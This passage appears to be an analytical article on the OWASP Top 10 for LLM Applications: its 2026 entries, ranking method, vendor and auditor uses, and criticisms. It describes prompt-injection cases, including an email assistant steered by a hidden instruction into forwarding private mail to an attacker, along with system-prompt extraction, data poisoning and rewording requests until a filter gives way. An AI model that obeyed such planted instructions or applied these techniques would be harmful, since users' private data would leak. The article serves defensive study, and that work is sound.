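# The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications: industry uptake and criticism

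## What the list contains and how it is ranked

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications ("the list") is a free guide to the ten security risks that its authors consider most serious in software built on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that offers free guidance on software security, first published the list in 2023. OWASP (2026) dates the current edition, the 2026 list, to August 3, 2026 and credits hundreds of AI security experts with developing it.

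The LLM list has the same purpose as OWASP's older and better-known Top 10 for web applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) says these lists help developers, data scientists and security staff set priorities. The lists are voluntary and carry no certification. Respan (2026), a company that sells testing tools for AI agents, points out that OWASP is neither a regulator nor a standards body, so its publications have no legal force of their own. A team that wants specific controls to check off needs a different OWASP document, such as the much longer Application Security Verification Standard. OWASP's AI Testing Guide provides test methods for AI systems, while the LLM list only names risks and gives advice about them.

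Each of the ten risk entries has a description, attack scenarios and mitigations. An appendix links the entries to nine outside frameworks, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a guide to the new edition by the security vendor Invicti. One is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of underlying software flaws that the US nonprofit MITRE maintains.

### Origin and editions

Steve Wilson, a software executive, wrote the first draft of the list in spring 2023 with help from ChatGPT. Volunteers then proposed more than 40 risks and cut them down to ten. They had little evidence except expert opinion. Wilson told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the risks were purely theoretical at the time.

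The 2025 list came out in November 2024, so an edition's year is not always its year of publication. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a post on a Taiwanese IT forum, found that OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 list as the latest on August 12, more than a week after the 2026 list had gone up elsewhere on the site.

### The ten entries

An LLM application is mostly ordinary software that gathers text, sends it to a model and uses the text that comes back. A model's context is everything it receives in one request: the user's message, instructions the developer wrote in advance (the system prompt), often some documents the software has looked up, and descriptions of any tools the model may call. An agent is a model that can call tools and take actions, often over several steps.

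The table gives the 2026 list in order. The definitions condense those of Respan and Eric.

| 2026 rank | Entry | What it covers | 2025 rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Input that makes a model behave in ways the developer did not intend, whether a user types it or someone hides it in content the model reads | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Personal, confidential or proprietary data reaching a channel that nobody authorized | 2 |
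| 3 | Excessive agency | Giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | Compromised or misdescribed models, datasets and software packages from outside suppliers | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Tampering with the data a model learns from or looks up, which can plant hidden behavior | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Missing limits on use of the model, leading to outages, runaway bills or theft of the model by copying | 10 |
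| 7 | Misinformation | Wrong or unsupported output that looks credible enough for a person or program to act on | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Outsiders extracting or reconstructing the system prompt and other material that users are not meant to see | 7 |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the similarity search that selects documents for the model, such as one customer's search returning another's files | 8 |
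| 10 | Improper output handling | Passing model output to a browser, database or other program without checking it | 5 |

Every entry has an identifier made of its rank and edition year, such as LLM01:2026 for prompt injection. The year matters because ranks can change between editions. LLM06, for example, changed from excessive agency in the 2025 list to unbounded consumption in the 2026 list, which is inconvenient for anyone who filed findings under the old numbers.

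The 2026 list includes a diagram of how the ten risks combine. Eric describes it as a set of concentric rings, with ways into a system on the outside, amplifiers in the middle and the resulting harms at the center. The amplifiers are excessive agency, hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses, and improper output handling. For example, an attacker might use prompt injection against an assistant that summarizes email, by sending a message with a buried instruction that the model follows when it reads the message. If the assistant can only read mail and show its owner a summary, the owner gets a bad summary. If the developer connected it through an extension that can also send mail, the excess permission lets the same instruction disclose sensitive information by making the assistant forward private messages to the attacker.

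Some entries are easy to confuse. Misinformation concerns output that is wrong, while improper output handling concerns output that another program uses unsafely. For example, a model may return accurate web code that causes damage when a browser runs it. Vector and embedding weaknesses can also be mistaken for prompt injection, since both can involve planted documents. Respan explains that attacks on the search layer differ because they exploit how the software measures similarity between texts, and many succeed even when the documents contain no instructions.

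Unbounded consumption is partly a financial risk, because large models are expensive to run and an attacker can trigger costly computation for almost nothing. Eilon Cohen of the security firm Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations, including repeated calls to the model and to outside services. Limiting the number of requests is therefore not enough to limit the bill. Cohen recommends budgets per user and per session, and limits on how many steps an agent may take.

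### What has moved since 2023

The 2025 edition made the larger changes to the categories. It added system prompt leakage and vector and embedding weaknesses. To make room, the project broadened model denial of service into unbounded consumption, which now includes model theft. It also dropped insecure plugin design as a separate entry. Excessive agency now covers what a tool may do, and supply chain covers where the tool came from. Overreliance became misinformation, which shifted the focus from the user who trusts a wrong answer to the wrong answer itself. The project removed the word "training" from training data poisoning because poisoning can also happen later, for instance in documents that the software looks up while it runs.

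The 2026 edition kept all ten categories and reordered eight of them. It renamed system prompt leakage to hidden context exposure, which now also covers tool descriptions, retrieved policy documents and anything else the application places in the context but hides from the user. The edition added newer attacks to existing entries. For example, instructions hidden in images or audio fall under prompt injection. According to Respan, the project reasoned that thin new categories would have fragmented the list for no benefit.

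Unbounded consumption rose the most, by four places. Excessive agency rose three places but has drawn more comment. Jeremy London of Keeper Security, another security company, says it rose because most early LLM applications were simple chat windows, whereas by 2026 agents with memory, file access and permissions had become normal. Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, is skeptical of the high rank. He told ReversingLabs that a system needs a good deal of agency to find and repair its own security gaps, so reducing that agency could make it less secure.

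Improper output handling fell five places, the steepest drop, even though its scope grew. It now includes programs that automatically fetch links in a model's output, which an attacker can exploit to steal data. An entry can fall because others became more urgent, which is how Invicti interprets this drop. The lower ranking alone doesn't justify relaxing output checks.

### How the project ranked the 2026 entries

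In earlier editions, practitioners ranked the risks by community vote, using their own judgment. For the 2026 list, the project added a record of incidents. ReversingLabs interviewed Wilson about this work and described roughly how it was done.

The project gathered reports of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and from a database of harms involving AI. It then built classifiers, programs that assign each report to a category. About 86 percent of the reports (6,639) had enough detail to sort, and the rest were excluded. The project then combined how often each kind of failure appeared in the sorted reports with the community vote, giving about three quarters of the weight to the vote and about one quarter to the incident record.

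The project's leaders kept the vote dominant because they regard the list as a consensus product and did not want one noisy year of data to outweigh practitioners' judgment. They estimate that giving the incident data a quarter of the weight is enough to move an entry by a tier where the vote and the data differ widely. The two sources agreed on excessive agency but differed on some other entries. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident data, while prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone.

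Caution about the data seems right, because a public database holds only the incidents that somebody noticed, chose to report and described well enough to be useful. The vote has a different weakness. Advait Patel, a security engineer who created OWASP's DockSec tool, observed that it captures what worries practitioners, while the incidents show what has caused harm. The three-to-one weighting is a judgment about which of these to trust more, and the project has not claimed otherwise.

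The ReversingLabs and Invicti accounts cover the weights and counts in detail, but neither gives the exact formula or any figure for how accurately the classifiers sort reports.

The missing formula matters because averaging each entry's two ranks, weighted 75/25, would not produce the published order. Prompt injection came first in the vote and eleventh or lower in the incident record, so its average could be no better than 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure is the entry on which, according to Invicti, the vote and the record fully agree. If both placed it second, its average would be 2 and it would head the list, which it does not. The project therefore probably combined scores, so that a wide lead in the vote counts for more than a narrow one. If both scores ran from 0 to 1, an entry that led another by more than a third of the scale in the vote would stay ahead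 whatever the incident record showed. How much the incident data could change the order therefore depends on how the project scaled the votes as well as on the 75/25 split.

Classifier accuracy matters most where one incident fits two entries. For example, if a chatbot leaked customer records after reading a hidden instruction, a classifier could file the report under prompt injection, the cause, or sensitive information disclosure, the result. If the classifiers file such incidents by result more often, causes will look rarer in the incident record than they are. An outsider cannot tell how large this effect is without an error rate, or at least the rules for sorting such cases.

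### The boundary with the agentic list

The 2026 edition is the first to explicitly distinguish between a model as a component and a model as an actor. A component is called by an application, which handles its output. An actor can use tools, keeps memory between sessions, and affects other systems. OWASP covers the risks of actors in a separate document, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published in December 2025.

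The division is easy to apply at the extremes. A feature that translates product reviews is a component, and a coding agent that can change a company's live systems is an actor. Much of what companies now build lies between the two, and the LLM list itself includes some risks specific to actors. Its third entry, excessive agency, is about models with tools and permissions, and its prompt injection entry covers malicious instructions that stay in a model's memory and affect later sessions. OWASP cross-references the overlapping material, notably from excessive agency and unbounded consumption, and advises readers to use both documents. In practice it is hard to avoid using both, because a chatbot that was plainly a component can become an actor once a developer gives it a memory and access to a calendar.

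## How vendors, standards writers and auditors use the list

The list gives people who build, sell, buy and audit AI software common names for risks. A tester can label a finding LLM01:2026, and a developer at another company can look up what it means and what OWASP recommends. This is the best-documented use of the list, but a modest one, because naming a risk does not reduce it.

### Testing tools and protective products

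Respan uses the list to label the failures its testing tool finds in customers' agents. The tool attacks an agent, changes tactics when the agent refuses, and records each attempt as refused, partial or successful. When an attack succeeds, the customer gets the prompt that caused the failure, the agent's reply or action, a severity rating and an OWASP identifier. The prompt and the agent's response are the evidence, and the identifier helps the customer file the finding and look up advice.

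Respan also gives each round of testing a letter grade, but warns that a good result covers only one run, with one scope and one budget. Testers can't find some of the risks on the list just by conversing with the application. To check for supply chain problems or poisoned data, they have to see how the company builds the application, where it keeps its models and how data gets in. Respan advises testers to mark any entry they couldn't check as untested, so that readers don't assume the application passed.

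Security vendors publish tables of the entries their products cover. Trend Micro has one for its Vision One platform. In *Stay Ahead of AI Threats*, Cardoso, McDuff and colleagues claim that the platform addresses nine of the ten entries on the 2025 list. Cardoso and colleagues claimed seven in an earlier version of the page. The table below condenses both versions.

| 2025 entry | What Trend Micro offers | Earlier version |
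|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt injection | Filtering of inputs and outputs, access control, a guard for AI applications | Covered |
| LLM02 Sensitive information disclosure | Traffic monitoring, checks on cloud settings, intrusion prevention | Covered |
| LLM03 Supply chain | Container security, checks on cloud settings, intrusion prevention | Covered |
| LLM04 Data and model poisoning | A scanner and guard for AI applications, checks on cloud settings, scanning of containers, code and files | In development |
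| LLM05 Improper output handling | Output sanitization and throttling, a scanner and guard for AI applications | Covered |
| LLM06 Excessive agency | Access control and auditing | Covered |
| LLM07 System prompt leakage | A scanner and guard for AI applications, searches for exposed credentials, tighter permissions | In development |
| LLM08 Vector and embedding weaknesses | Container security, intrusion prevention, AI application security | Covered |
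| LLM09 Misinformation | Nothing yet | In development |
| LLM10 Unbounded consumption | Rate limiting and throttling | Covered |

A buyer can use the table to work out which product to ask about. It is much less useful for judging how well each product works, because "addresses" can mean very different amounts of protection. For unbounded consumption, for example, Trend Micro offers only rate limiting and throttling, which don't cap the bill on their own. For excessive agency, it offers access control and auditing. These may reveal that an assistant has too many permissions, but the customer's developers still have to remove the excess ones. Respan places most of the remedy for excessive agency in the application's own code.

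The table also doesn't show how much of the rise from seven to nine comes from new protection and how much from a more generous count. Both new rows list AI Application Security, a product Trend Micro added between the two versions. They also list container security and checks on cloud settings, which the company already offered when it described its coverage of the two risks as still in development. Those older products may have gained features in the meantime.

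Trend Micro defers only one entry, misinformation, for which it promises tools to check output for accuracy, bias and potential harm. Critics dispute whether misinformation belongs on a security list. Either way, software that inspects traffic and settings can spot a leaked password much more easily than a false statement about a refund policy.

A new edition also gives vendors a chance to promote their products. Eleven days after the date of the 2026 list, Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, linked excessive agency and hidden context exposure to a firewall for AI applications sold by Akamai, an internet infrastructure company. Meiri's team had studied more than 170 AI assistants and found that an assistant may refuse a direct request for sensitive data yet still reveal its tools and limits, which helps an attacker plan. This finding is a good reason to take hidden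 context exposure seriously, but Akamai had not yet released its detector for this kind of probing. Meiri also writes that both entries gained prominence in 2026, but hidden context exposure fell from seventh place to eighth, although its definition broadened.

### Cloud providers' guidance

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, uses the list mainly to organize advice to customers. AWS's *Architect defense-in-depth security for generative AI applications using the OWASP Top 10* (2024) covers the risks, then the general security of the customer's cloud setup, and finally an example application with several layers of defense. The post is meant to show how customers can use AWS to "increase your security posture and confidence", but it leaves most of the building to them. It is also partly a sales document. Christopher Rae, who co-wrote it, has the job of speeding up adoption of AWS security services,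 according to AWS.

Other AWS guidance treats the list as a starting point for design. AWS's *Layer 3*, part of a guide to generative AI platforms, loosely tells customers to "adhere to" the top ten risks and to identify their own strategies and controls for a layered defense. AWS's *Threat modeling for generative AI applications* tells teams to decide first how much freedom to give the model and any agents, and then where the application will check identities and permissions. It advises them to align this process with the list and with ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

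How much of the list a customer has to address depends on what the customer has built. AWS's *Secure a generative AI assistant with OWASP Top 10 mitigation* sorts applications by how much of the system the customer controls. A company that only uses a public chatbot leaves most of the application's security to the provider, while a company that trains or fine-tunes a model has to secure the model too. The post covers only a common case between these two, in which a company builds its own assistant on an existing model. A customer who fine-tunes a model would need more advice on poisoning than a mapping for that case provides.

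Microsoft describes the threat detection for AI services in Defender for Cloud, its cloud security product, as "based on the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs". The threats it names are direct and indirect prompt injection, malicious links, and ASCII smuggling, which hides text in characters that people can't see. Elsewhere, Microsoft adds wallet abuse, meaning attacks that run up the customer's bill, and suspicious access to AI resources. A monitor can catch these attacks while the application is running, but a poisoned dataset may do its damage long before then, so "based on" doesn't imply that the product covers all ten entries.

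People who respond to these alerts may find a different framework more useful. In December 2025, *The Microsoft Defender for AI Alerts*, by Microsoft employee anas_hadidi (2025), aligned the alerts with ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' techniques. That makes sense for staff who need to know what an intruder is doing and may try next.

In *OWASP LLM top 10 risks*, a post on Microsoft's forum, miksingh (2025) asked for more detailed documentation that would match every AI service on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, with the ten risks. The user expected Microsoft to have built in some controls and to leave others to the customer, perhaps depending on the service tier. The thread shows no replies, though that doesn't prove Microsoft lacks such a document. The question is worth asking any cloud provider, because a control that each side expects the other to supply may not exist.

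### Links to other frameworks

The nine frameworks in the 2026 list's appendix include CWE, ATLAS and ATT&CK, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, produced in partnership with OWASP. OWASP also names its own list for agents and work by NIST, the US standards agency. The catalogues of attacks and flaws help with individual threats, while NIST's AI Risk Management Framework covers how an organization manages risk. A bank that already tracks threats by ATT&CK technique can use the appendix to add prompt injection to its existing records, which is easier than starting a separate system for AI.

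OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (September 2026) links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks. According to *genai security crosswalk*, PkgStats' description of the crosswalk's software package, the frameworks include the EU AI Act, NIST's AI and cybersecurity frameworks, ISO standards for information security and AI management, and the criteria for SOC 2, a common type of audit for technology suppliers.

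OWASP supplies these links itself, so a row that connects prompt injection to the EU AI Act gives the project's view of which legal duties are relevant. It doesn't mean that EU lawmakers had the list in mind, or that a company that follows OWASP's advice has met its duties under the Act. The rows for NIST and ISO don't show that either body endorses the list. A standard may cite the list only as background reading, and companies have to test against the entries only when a standard, contract or audit plan requires it. CyberSaint sells compliance software, but its *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* clearly states that neither of OWASP's lists is a compliance framework.

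The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that writes security guidance, has published *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* (Rempe, 2025), which matches each entry on the 2025 list with the Alliance's own recommendations. For excessive agency these include bounded tasks, human checkpoints and logging, which all fit well. Other matches are weaker. The advice on improper output handling includes scanning for hallucinations, bias and toxicity, which wouldn't stop a browser from running malicious code written by a model. For more on unbounded consumption, Rempe refers readers to *Using AI for Offensive Security*, which, judging by its title, seems an unlikely source of advice on spending limits. It is worth checking each row of a mapping like this before relying on it.

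OWASP may have influenced formal standards more directly through a separate project, the *AI Exchange*, which offers 384 pages of free guidance on AI security. By its own account, the project shaped ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on AI security, and the draft security standard for the EU AI Act. Because the Exchange and the Top 10 share the OWASP name, readers can easily mistake the Exchange's standards work for evidence that regulators have adopted the Top 10.

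### Why a mapping is weak audit evidence

OWASP's documents appear in procurement questionnaires and audit findings, and Respan says that auditors and large buyers treat them as a baseline. A supplier might answer such a questionnaire with a table that pairs each entry on the list with a related control, but an auditor also needs to know whether each control is switched on, covers the whole application and works.

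Suppose a company's table lists an input filter as the control against prompt injection in its customer service assistant. The filter checks what customers type but not the documents that the assistant looks up. The entry is accurate, yet an instruction hidden in a document still reaches the model. An auditor would have to look beyond the table to find this gap, either by tracing where the assistant gets its text or by planting a harmless instruction in a document and checking whether the assistant follows it.

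Some publishers warn about this limit. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, describes its mapping from generative AI controls to rules for detecting attacks on agents as "one-way and lossy". It explains that the rules address matters related to a control's purpose but aren't equivalent to the control. The mapping doesn't involve the OWASP list, but the warning also applies to a table that pairs the list's excessive agency risk with an auditing product.

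Turning the list's entries into controls makes them easier to audit. *OWASP / LLM Top 10*, a framework from the AI governance company LatticeFlow, has 40 controls for the ten risks on the 2025 list. LatticeFlow refined the controls against what vendors actually do, to reflect what is "practically enforceable". This makes the controls more realistic, but if current practice is poor, the framework may drop a control that the risk calls for because few vendors can meet it.

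The Cloud Security Alliance has separate documents for the audit itself. Its AI Controls Matrix is a catalogue of controls, and *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* gives auditors procedures for judging whether a company that builds AI applications has implemented those controls effectively. The need for such guidelines suggests that a mapping alone does not settle that question.

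### The cost of renumbering

LLM06 has changed its meaning twice, from sensitive information disclosure in 2023 to excessive agency and then to unbounded consumption. Respan's comparison of the three editions shows the same for every number from LLM03 to LLM08. Only LLM01 has kept its meaning throughout.

| Number | 2023 list | 2025 list | 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM03 | Training data poisoning | Supply chain | Excessive agency |
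| LLM04 | Model denial of service | Data and model poisoning | Supply chain |
| LLM05 | Supply chain vulnerabilities | Improper output handling | Data and model poisoning |
| LLM06 | Sensitive information disclosure | Excessive agency | Unbounded consumption |
| LLM07 | Insecure plugin design | System prompt leakage | Misinformation |
| LLM08 | Excessive agency | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Hidden context exposure |

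Respan advises companies to record the edition of the list with every finding, because the same number can refer to different risks in different editions. For example, a tester in 2025 might report that a company's email assistant failed LLM06, meaning that it had permissions it didn't need. In 2026 a colleague might look up LLM06 in a different edition, find unbounded consumption, set a spending limit and close the ticket without changing the assistant's permissions. If the tester had written LLM06:2025, the colleague would have known which edition to open.

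Not everyone gives the year when citing a code from the list. AWS's *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications*, the documentation for a sample project, describes a data field that stores the codes LLM01 to LLM10 without a year. The documentation refers readers to the 2025 list, but somebody who sees only an exported record would have to guess which edition applies. Cyber Security News' article *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* includes a table that matches seven of the ten codes to the wrong entry. For instance, the table lists LLM06 as insecure output handling, although the article's text correctly places output handling tenth.

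A new edition also creates work for anyone who has published material about the old one. In April 2025, AWS revised two posts about data authorization to match the 2025 list, more than four months after OWASP released it. IBM's *Securing Generative AI Solutions*, which places the risks on a diagram of an agent's architecture, still describes version 1. OWASP also has old numbers in circulation, since the copy of its crosswalk that PkgStats describes uses the 2025 list.

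Dated identifiers are easy to convert from 2025 to 2026 because the same ten categories remain, but claims of coverage take more care. A product that Trend Micro matched with system prompt leakage in 2025 may not protect the other material that hidden context exposure now covers. The company would have to check the product against the new definition before carrying the claim over.

### Sponsors and uptake figures

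Security companies help fund the project. OWASP (2024) announced the sponsorship program alongside the 2025 list, explaining that the OWASP Foundation could provide only limited resources. It offered three levels of sponsorship and told companies that sponsoring would enhance their reputation as thought leaders. The first eleven sponsors included Palo Alto Networks, Snyk and several AI security startups. In September 2026, OWASP (2026) added F5 and WitnessAI as Gold sponsors and Evoke Security and Mondoo as Silver sponsors.

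A company that sells protection against prompt injection benefits when a respected nonprofit calls prompt injection the top risk, and a sponsor also gets to put its name beside that judgment. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* presents the 2025 list next to the company's own security products. Trend Micro, a Gold sponsor, says it sets its platform's priorities around the list. Cardoso and colleagues add that the sponsorship shows a commitment to "actively shaping" industry standards, but they give no example.

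Companies contribute people as well as money. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, is chief AI and product officer at the security company Exabeam, and Palo Alto Networks says it contributes to the list. Security companies employ many of the people who know these attacks best, so a list written without those people would probably be worse. The sponsorships and jobs are a reason to want an open record of how the project makes its decisions, though they aren't evidence that a sponsor changed an entry or its rank.

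OWASP's own figures show a lot of interest. People downloaded the 2026 list more than 10,000 times in its first 48 hours, and the wider project on generative AI security has passed 30,000 members on LinkedIn. OWASP reported more than 5,500 community members in November 2024, but it may have counted them differently, so comparing the two membership figures doesn't give a reliable growth rate.

Download counts and LinkedIn group membership don't show how many organizations use the list. One person can download it twice, and a company can share a single copy among a hundred developers. Joining the LinkedIn group takes one click, and the group covers all of the project's work, including its guidance on agents. Measuring use would require a survey of security teams on which tests, purchases or design decisions they had changed because of the list.

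Cardoso and colleagues cite a survey on AI security more broadly, from the World Economic Forum's outlook for 2025, in which only 37 percent of organizations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them. Someone at the other 63 percent may well have read the list, but those organizations had no regular check before deployment in which to use it.

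## Criticism of the categories: safety mixed with security, and uneven entries

Some risks on the list involve no attacker. For example, an airline may have to pay if its chatbot misstates the refund policy. Critics disagree about whether such failures belong on the list. Some also object that several entries combine unrelated threats or recommend the wrong defenses.

### Where security ends and safety begins

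In this debate, security concerns harm caused by an adversary, and safety concerns harm from a system's own errors or content. Published definitions make a similar distinction. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* defines security as preventing "unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification, or destruction". *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) defines AI safety as helping to ensure that systems behave ethically, reliably, fairly and in line with human values.

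The distinction between safety and security matters because attackers adapt. If a filter catches 99 percent of a chatbot's harmful answers, customers who ask ordinary questions see a hundredth as many of them. But an attacker can keep rewording a request until one version gets through, then reuse it.

Several entries cover both safety and security harms. The first three rows of the table summarize OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure*, *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* and *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*. The last two illustrate descriptions by Infosecurity Magazine and ReversingLabs.

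| Entry | With an adversary | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive information disclosure | An attacker gets past input filters and extracts private data | A user receives someone else's personal data because the developer failed to remove it |
| Data and model poisoning | A competitor plants false documents in the training data | A developer trains a model on unchecked data that turns out to be biased |
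| Misinformation | An attacker publishes malicious code under a package name that coding assistants often invent | A medical chatbot gives patients bad advice |
| Excessive agency | An attacker manipulates an assistant into deleting files | An assistant deletes files after misreading an ambiguous request |
| Unbounded consumption | An attacker sends requests that are expensive to process | An agent gets stuck in a loop and uses up the budget |

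Mixing safety with security does little harm in the entries on excessive agency and unbounded consumption, because one fix often addresses both. An assistant that can't delete files won't delete them for an attacker or by mistake. Misinformation is harder to defend as a security entry. A security team can block a malicious package, but it usually can't make a medical chatbot more accurate. OWASP lists the chatbot case under "Example Attack Scenarios" while acknowledging that it needs no malicious attacker.

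The dispute predates the 2025 list. In *Securing AI*, Haller (2024) called overreliance, the 2023 entry that preceded misinformation, "a pure business risk, not related to IT". That goes too far, since a developer who installs a package whose name an LLM invented can let an attacker into the company's systems.

### Threats and defenses that don't match

Rich Harang, who works in LLM security, contributed to the 2023 list but not to the 2025 one. In his January 2025 blog post *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release*, he praised the entries on prompt injection, improper output handling and excessive agency. He would rename the excessive agency entry "Failure to Implement Least Privilege", after the rule that software should have only the permissions it needs. His main complaint was that in other entries the title, the threats and the recommended defenses don't match.

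Sensitive information disclosure is one of Harang's fullest examples. He found that the entry conflates leaks of training data, leaks of what users type in, and an older attack called Proof Pudding, which he doubts involved generative AI at all. OWASP also recommended homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it. A hospital could use it to send an encrypted question to a model on a cloud company's computers and get back an encrypted answer, without the company being able to read either.

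Homomorphic encryption protects a user's data from whoever runs the model. The entry, however, is mainly about users getting private data out of a model. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because a user who asks the model for someone's medical history can decrypt the answer and read it. Harang therefore called homomorphic encryption "the wrong tool" for this threat, and added that it isn't very practical yet.

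He is less convincing on differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single record has much effect on the result. He thought OWASP was suggesting it as a general defense against adversarial attacks, but OWASP wrote that the noise makes it harder for attackers to "reverse-engineer individual data points", which fairly describes the technique's purpose.

Harang's criticism of data and model poisoning is more serious. OWASP made ten recommendations, including keeping a version history of datasets, but it didn't tell developers to restrict who can change the training data. The closest recommendation is to prevent the model from reaching unintended data sources, which doesn't stop someone from tampering with an approved source. Harang considers access control the most important defense, because cleaning a dataset achieves little if somebody can contaminate it again. If an attacker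 stole an employee's password and added false documents, a version history could help the company find and reverse the change, but tighter permissions might have prevented it if that employee had no need to edit the data.

In the same entry, OWASP mistakenly advises developers to test a model's robustness with "adversarial techniques, such as federated learning". Federated learning trains a model on data that stays on many separate machines. As Harang points out, it is a privacy measure for training and doesn't test robustness.

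Other problems are mostly about which entry an item belongs in. Harang would move LeftoverLocals, an attack that recovers other people's session data from the memory of graphics chips, out of the supply chain entry because the rest of that entry is about tampering. He also noticed that the unbounded consumption entry begins with outages and costs but then turns to copying the model. OWASP suggested watermarks for this, which may help an owner recognize a copy but don't stop anyone from making one.

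He objected mainly to the name of the system prompt leakage entry. In his view, system prompts are effectively public, and the danger is that developers believe otherwise. A developer who puts a password in the system prompt has made the mistake before any attack. He wanted OWASP's first piece of advice to be keeping all security controls outside the model, which it listed fourth.

Harang described these criticisms as one person's opinion after a first reading, and he still thought the list was a "net good" because it draws attention to risks people may not know about. Most of his complaints call for better editing, but the two about misinformation and about vector and embedding weaknesses could mean removing those entries.

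### Whether misinformation belongs

Harang thought OWASP's content on misinformation was fine, but called the subject "not really strictly a security issue" and would have put it somewhere else. Chang and colleagues at Cisco, the networking company, made nearly the opposite complaint in December 2025. They compared several frameworks and gave OWASP a "No" for content safety, which covers harmful and deceptive material, and another for systems that handle images and sound as well as text. The 2026 list now includes instructions hidden in images and audio under prompt injection.

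Cisco's own framework got a "Yes" in all seven rows of the comparison, which isn't surprising, since Cisco chose the rows and had designed the framework around most of them. The framework has 25 categories of harmful content alongside 40 attack techniques. Chang and colleagues argue for combining the two because attackers do, for instance by using prompt injection to get past a content filter while also stealing training data. That is a good reason to test for both together, but a weaker one for putting both on a list of ten, where each new entry on content would push out an attack.

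OWASP kept misinformation in the 2026 list and raised it from ninth to seventh. According to Invicti, the gap between its low place in the vote and its high place in the incident record was the widest of any entry. OWASP's explanation is that models now do more than answer questions, and when a program acts on a model's output, "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action". Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that reports a critical flaw that doesn't exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. An agent with permission to change live systems could act on the same error itself. The vote had three quarters of the weight, which limited how far the incident data could raise misinformation.

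The security company Mend.io attributes the gap to practitioners being used to thinking about attackers, while many of the recorded failures involved none. It also calls the failures without an attacker the most expensive. The ranking doesn't support that, because OWASP counted how often each kind of failure appeared and didn't measure its cost.

OWASP's reply shows that wrong answers do a lot of harm, which Harang never denied. He asked whether they belong on a security list, and their frequency doesn't settle that. A better defense of the entry is that attackers can cause these errors on purpose. SecureFlag's *Misinformation Vulnerability in LLM*, a page in the training company's knowledge base, warns that an attacker may use ordinary-looking claims to make a model assert something false. For example, a customer might tell a refund assistant that a manager has already approved the payment.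 SecureFlag recommends checking such claims against an authoritative record before the software acts. This would stop both the dishonest customer and a refund that the model had approved by mistake.

The entry is therefore easier to justify for software that acts on a model's output, but Harang's objection still holds for a chatbot that only produces text, such as the one that gives bad medical advice.

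### Harang's points in the 2026 edition

The 2026 list addresses Harang's criticism most clearly in its treatment of system prompts. According to Invicti, OWASP now tells developers to assume that outsiders can discover anything in the hidden context. OWASP also gives more prominence to protecting the system around the model, which is close to what Harang wanted the advice to put first. However, the new name, hidden context exposure, still emphasizes the leak, while Harang saw the problem as the developer's misplaced trust.

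Much of the other criticism still applies. Harang thought OWASP could split the vector and embedding weaknesses entry among prompt injection, excessive agency and supply chain, but Invicti reports that the entry's scope hasn't changed. The unbounded consumption entry now includes advice on spending caps, which suits its title better, but according to Infosecurity Magazine it still combines outages, runaway costs and model copying. Neither publication reports a change to the advice on homomorphic encryption or on access to training data.

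### One email, several entries

Better editing wouldn't remove all of the overlap, because one attack can involve several weaknesses. Take again the assistant that summarizes an employee's email and obeys an instruction, hidden in an incoming message, to forward private mail to an attacker. Four entries on the 2026 list fit these facts:

- **Prompt injection (LLM01:2026):** the attacker's text changed what the model did.
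- **Sensitive information disclosure (LLM02:2026):** private mail reached an outsider.
- **Excessive agency (LLM03:2026):** the assistant could send mail, which it didn't need for writing summaries.
- **Improper output handling (LLM10:2026):** the application carried out the model's request to forward the mail without checking the recipient.

With a few more details, the other six categories could apply too. Supply chain would apply if the mail connector came from a careless supplier, and hidden context exposure if the attacker had first extracted a description of the assistant's tools. Vector and embedding weaknesses would apply if a flawed similarity search had selected the message. Unbounded consumption would apply if the assistant kept forwarding mail until it used up the budget, and misinformation if it then told the employee that nothing had happened and the employee believed it.

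Data and model poisoning is the most debatable. A message planted among the documents the assistant looks up could count as poisoned data. Harang suggests calling it poisoning when someone adds junk for the model to repeat, and prompt injection when someone tries to control the output precisely. By his rule, this email is prompt injection wherever the application stores it.

The overlap is useful to developers because it shows them several places to stop the attack, such as the assistant's permission to send mail. It also makes it harder to file each incident under a single entry, since this one could reasonably go under any of the four.

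### What turns up in GitHub's advisories

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by allowing several labels per case. The researchers studied security advisories on GitHub, a code-sharing site. These advisories warn users about a flaw in a software package and list the affected versions. A keyword search found 295 advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned LLM-related components. The researchers excluded 35 about packages with little connection to LLMs and randomly sampled 100 of the rest.

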